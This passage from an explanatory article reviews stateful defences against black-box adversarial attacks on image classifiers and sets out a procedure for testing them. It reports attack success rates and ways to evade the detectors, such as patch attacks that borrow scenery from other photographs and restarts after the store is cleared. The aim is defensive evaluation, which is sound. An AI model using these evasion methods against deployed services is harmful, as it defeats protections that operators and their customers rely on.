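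The results show that hiding the verdict was not enough to protect Blacklight. Without seeing any rejections, the learned attack succeeded on 98% of the pictures with BAGS and 78% with HSJA. It had an advantage, because the limit of 5,000 queries applies to each picture and leaves out the queries the attacker had already used to practise on others. For an attacker who had to practise on a live service, those queries would count too.

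*The Adaptive Arms Race* concludes that attackers who adapt will inevitably get past a defence whose policy stays fixed. The results against the fixed radius support this. The results against the frozen policy are less clear, since the learned version of HSJA beat it on only 2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, though on handwritten digits the rates were 39% for BAGS and 36% for HSJA. The paper's theory doesn't settle the matter, because it shows how an attacker can learn to maximise the number of undetected queries, which an attacker could also do by sending unrelated images that don't help the attack.

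Retraining the defence brought the success rates back down each time. When both sides learned at once, the rate in the attacker's best runs ranged from 1% to 36%, depending on the dataset, the classifier and the attack. But an operator may not have the right attack to train on. When the defence was trained on a different attack, it did no better than Blacklight, and OARS with HSJA succeeded on 50% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

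The choice of wrong answer also matters. Near the decision boundary, the two most likely classes are usually the original class and the attacker's target. If the defence returned the second most likely class for every query there, it would swap the two labels, and an attacker who realised this could swap them back. Swapping the labels for about half of these queries would confuse the attacker most. Always returning the original class would also deprive the attack of information, but the attacker could recognise the steady pattern.

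This defence gives ordinary users more wrong answers. With no attack under way, it lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.69% to between 90.5% and 91.0%. On a service with a million queries a day, that drop would mean 7,000 to 12,000 extra mistakes daily. At its usual false positive rate, Blacklight would reject about 2,000 of these queries, and those customers would know to try again.

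## Testing a defence that is said to resist the attack

OARS largely failed against AdvQDet, QPA and GWAD, but each defence's own designers ran those tests. In 2026 Ali and colleagues, most of them at Birmingham City University, retested all three defences. They had not helped build any of the defences, but they were promoting their own attack.

They write that all three papers claim a 0% success rate for OARS, but only *AdvQDet* does. Li and colleagues report an average of 4.08% against QPA, and Park and colleagues report 5% for Square against GWAD. For QPA the mistake matters little, because the retest used ImageNet, where Li and colleagues reported 0% for all six attacks.

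Ali and colleagues retested GWAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and QPA and AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet pictures each. The classifier returned scores, so the results don't cover hard-label services. Each run allowed 8,000 queries per picture against GWAD and 700 against the other two. For QPA and AdvQDet, they also reran the attacks with a new random seed on the pictures that had survived, and added any new successes to the total.

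Every attack except Ali and colleagues' own patch attack was a version of Square, which normally paints one square at a time. The patch attack searches for a change to the centre of a picture, surrounds that centre with the edges of a different photograph in each query, and restores the original edges at the end. The table gives results for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, which the OARS runs presumably used too. A dash means Ali and colleagues give no figure.

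| Defence | Attack | Success, first run | Success after four restarts | Queries flagged, first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Square, one square | 99.8% | – | 0.7% |
| QPA | Square, OARS version | 4.0% | 7.0% | 92.3% |
| QPA | Square, one square | 32.5% | 41.5% | 98.1% |
| QPA | Square, 150 squares | 59.5% | 67.5% | 17.2% |
| QPA | Patch attack | 34.5% | 54.5% | 2.6% |
| AdvQDet | Square, OARS version | 0% | 0% | 99.57% |
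| AdvQDet | Square, one square | 4.5% | – | – |
| AdvQDet | Square, 170 squares | 14.0% | 23.0% | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | Patch attack | 21.0% | 34.5% | 40.6% |

OARS failed against AdvQDet, but other attacks had some success against all three defences. An ordinary attack that predates OARS beat GWAD on almost every picture (99.4% in the paper's text, 99.8% in its table). The retest suggests a six-step test procedure, and its results show what can go wrong when a tester skips a step.

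### 1. Fix the norm and the budget

A tester should start with the size of change that the defence's designers claim it withstands. Park and colleagues allowed changes with an $\ell_2$ norm up to a tenth of the picture's. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, Square found an adversarial example within that limit for only 14.9% of the pictures, so the 99.8% figure exaggerates how badly GWAD fails by its own standard. Ali and colleagues also tried a budget of 0.01. Square then succeeded on 63.8% of the pictures, and stayed within Park and colleagues' limit on 63.7%. GWAD therefore fails even within its designers' limit, and 63.7% is the figure to compare with their results.

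For QPA, the gap between ordinary Square's 1% under $\ell_2$ and 32.5% under $\ell_\infty$ is harder to interpret. Ali and colleagues put it down to the norm, but their $\ell_2$ budgets were 0.5 and 1.0, apparently as plain distances. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so changing every value by 0.05 covers a distance of

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 19.4$$

The $\ell_\infty$ attack had a perturbation budget at least 19 times as large, which could explain the whole difference. A tester who doesn't match the budgets can easily mistake the effect of a larger budget for a weakness in the defence.

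### 2. Check the attack's settings on an undefended model

Painting 150 squares is the same change that the OARS version of Square makes, but with the number fixed in advance. This fixed version succeeded on 59.5% of the pictures against QPA, compared with 4% for OARS, and QPA flagged only 17% of its queries. So QPA mostly accepted a setting that still gave Square useful answers, which is the kind of setting the adapt stage is supposed to find.

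It probably missed this setting for two reasons. Feng and colleagues' search on ImageNet stops at 100 squares, so it could never reach 150 if Ali and colleagues kept that limit. The first search also sends 15 queries, about as many as QPA answers before it starts judging a series, so QPA may have been flagging the attack by the time the search ended. The retest shows that OARS fails against QPA with roughly its published settings, but not that every adapt-and-resample attack would.

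To avoid this problem, the tester can switch the defence off, raise each parameter until the attack stops working, and use that value as the upper limit for the search. Without this check, a success rate of 0% may only mean that the search stopped too soon. The check also exposes attacks that were weak from the start. A weak attack is the most likely explanation for Lee and colleagues' 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10.

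The test should also include the ordinary version of each attack. Ali and colleagues found that GWAD detects the Square attack better when the attack paints many squares than when it paints one. This would explain why the OARS version did so badly against GWAD in Park and colleagues' tests, where adapting made the attack worse.

Laboratory tests can also overstate how well an attack works. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, 2025) reports that attacks on real cloud services work less well than research papers suggest, and attributes the difference to several common mistakes in those papers. An operator can reduce this risk by running the undefended test through the same interface that customers use.

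### 3. Let the attack continue after rejections

Some researchers still stop at the first detection. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests a new attack on Blacklight and counts every detected attack as a failure. A real attacker could carry on after being detected, and doing so was enough for SurFree to beat Blacklight on most CIFAR-10 pictures. In the retest, QPA flagged about 120 of the 700 queries in an average run with 150 squares. A tester who stopped at the first flag would probably have recorded many of the successful runs as failures.

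The tester should also record when each attack succeeds, because a success rate alone doesn't distinguish a weakness in the detector from one in the classifier. When ordinary Square beat AdvQDet, it always did so on the first query, before the store held anything similar. When Square used 170 squares, AdvQDet answered only about two of the 700 queries in a run, so those successes were little more than lucky guesses. No stateful defence can prevent them, and the remedy is a more robust classifier. With one square, Square got about 13 answers per run from QPA. This is consistent with a weakness in the detector, since QPA can't judge queries until it has received enough of them.

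### 4. Restart after the store is cleared

The Blacklight and QPA papers both consider an attacker who waits for the operator to clear the store, and both conclude that the wait would be too long to be practical, but their estimates assume a rather weak attacker.

Li and colleagues estimated that an attack on Blacklight would take three years. They assumed the attacker uses ordinary HSJA, whose queries nearly always collide, and so can send only about one query a day. The OARS version of HSJA takes about 1,600 queries on the same dataset and doesn't need to wait for a reset. Even with ordinary HSJA, an attacker could work on 100 pictures in parallel, since attacks on unrelated pictures should rarely collide with one another. After three years this attacker would have about 100 adversarial examples, an average of one every 11 days.

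The estimate of 333 days for QPA is based on an average over 24 combinations of attack and dataset. One of them, NES on handwritten digits, takes 49,570 queries and raises that average. The median is about 2,400 queries, which would take 119 days. By Li and colleagues' figures for each combination, nine of the 24 would finish in under 40 days, including Square on ImageNet in 20 and SurFree on CelebaHQ in 11.

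An attacker can also start over after each reset instead of resuming. If the operator clears the store daily, the four restarts in the table take five days. After nine restarts, or ten days, the patch attack had beaten AdvQDet on 39% of the pictures at a budget of 0.05. The AdvQDet paper doesn't specify how often to clear the store. Clearing it less often would slow this attacker proportionally, but would require more storage and probably cause more false positives.

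A tester who runs each attack only once can't reliably work out how often it would succeed over repeated runs. The patch attack beat AdvQDet on 21% of the pictures in its first run. If every remaining picture had the same 21% chance in each later run, the total after five runs would have been 69%. The actual total was 34.5%, because some pictures are much harder to attack than others. According to Ali and colleagues' supplement, the first run brought 42 successes and the next four brought 9, 9, 7 and 2. The tester can stop once new successes become rare.

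Ali and colleagues raised the budget to 0.07 after ten runs and to 0.09 after sixteen. The patch attack's total against AdvQDet reached 75.5% after 21 restarts, up from 39%. Much of that rise seems to come from the larger budgets, because the tenth run added only one success, while the first run at 0.07 added 14 and the first at 0.09 added 20. A budget of 0.09 lets each colour value change by 23 of its 255 steps, nearly twice the usual limit. A report on such a test should therefore give the total at each budget.

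### 5. Measure false positives on ordinary pictures that look alike

Ali and colleagues measured some of the false positive rates that *AdvQDet* does not report. They tested the defence on photographs of German traffic signs, using the similarity threshold of 0.95 that AdvQDet's designers had chosen for that dataset. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of stop signs, 32% of speed limit 30 signs, and 73% of speed limit 80 signs. At a threshold of 0.90, the rates for the seven signs they tested ranged from 16% to 100%.

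The problem extends beyond signs to ImageNet, where AdvQDet flagged 6% of lemons and 58% of great white sharks at its designers' own threshold of 0.90. These rates come from 50 pictures per class, and Ali and colleagues note that the rate isn't high for every class, so they can't be treated as an overall rate.

These figures count only matches between pictures of different classes. Two customers who photograph the same kind of sign could also set off the detector, so a real service might flag even more. Matches between classes are particularly harmful because AdvQDet responds with the stored answer for the most similar earlier picture, so a driver's camera could get the label of a different speed limit. In a collection of skin photographs, 97% of the pictures of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, matched a picture labelled non-cancerous, so the service could report a cancer as harmless.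 Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining AdvQDet's extra vectors on such pictures might help.

The test should include ordinary pictures that are at least as similar to each other as those the service's customers send. Without ordinary pictures, a detector that flags almost everything will look excellent. Using random photographs from a varied collection is not much better, since Blacklight does well on those but badly on video frames, which are more alike.

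### 6. Add an attack designed for the defence

AdvQDet's encoder learned to ignore noise, cropping and changes of colour. The patch attack changes the scenery instead, so successive queries look like different photographs. In the first run, AdvQDet flagged only 41% of these queries. When Ali and colleagues filled the edges with random noise, AdvQDet flagged 99.57% of the queries, and the attack succeeded on 5% of the pictures.

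Some of the patch attack's success would have come from guessing alone. After nine restarts at a budget of 0.05, it had beaten AdvQDet on 39% of the pictures, but Square with 170 squares had reached 24.5% with hardly any answers. After 21 restarts, with the larger budgets, the totals were 75.5% and 49%. The gaps of 14.5 and 26.5 percentage points are a better estimate of how much evading the detector helped.

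Ali and colleagues then added random resized cropping, in which the service cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it to full size. This removes some of the borrowed scenery, so the queries look more alike. Cropping cut the patch attack's final success rate from 75.5% to 49%, and the rate after nine restarts at a budget of 0.05 from 39% to 21.5%. AdvQDet flagged 56% of the queries in the first run, up from 41%. Some of the benefit may come from cropping making the classifier's scores less reliable for the attacker, rather than from better detection.

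A longer version of the patch attack, with up to 5,000 queries and other changes, recovered some of the success lost to cropping. It raised first-run success against the cropped pictures from 11% to 17%. Ali and colleagues don't report how cropping affects the classifier's accuracy or the false positive rate. An operator would need both figures before using cropping as a defence, because a random crop can easily remove the part of a picture that identifies it.

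To design an attack for another defence, the tester can identify what the detector relies on and look for a way to remove it while still getting useful answers. For example, GWAD relies on attack queries arriving close together, and Lee and colleagues' second phase relies on a drift in the classifier's scores. A tester who skips this step learns only how the defence copes with attacks meant for other defences. AAA, which distorts scores, also did well until Fu and colleagues tried an attacker who switched direction when stuck.

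### How many trials are enough

A success rate of 0% is still an estimate. If an attack's true success rate is $p$, the probability that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest true rate that is compatible with the result, as a one-sided 95% bound:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Pictures attacked, with no success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
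| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An attack that has failed 20 times could still work about one time in seven. A success rate of 3% may also be too high, depending on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs only one adversarial example, from any picture, has a 95% chance of getting it from 100 pictures at that rate.

Claims of perfect detection also need scrutiny, because they can rest on very few attacks. Blacklight's perfect record against query blinding comes from only 20 runs of each attack per setting. For HSJA with all three alterations combined, only three of the 20 attacks succeeded, and detecting all three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

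Testing for false positives requires much larger samples, because the acceptable rates are much lower. Suppose an operator with a million queries a day can tolerate 100 wrongful rejections, a rate of 0.01%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below this, the tester needs about 30,000 ordinary queries with no false alarms, sent while the store is as full as it gets in normal use. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, so 30,000 frames from a few dozen videos would be much weaker evidence than 30,000 pictures from different customers.
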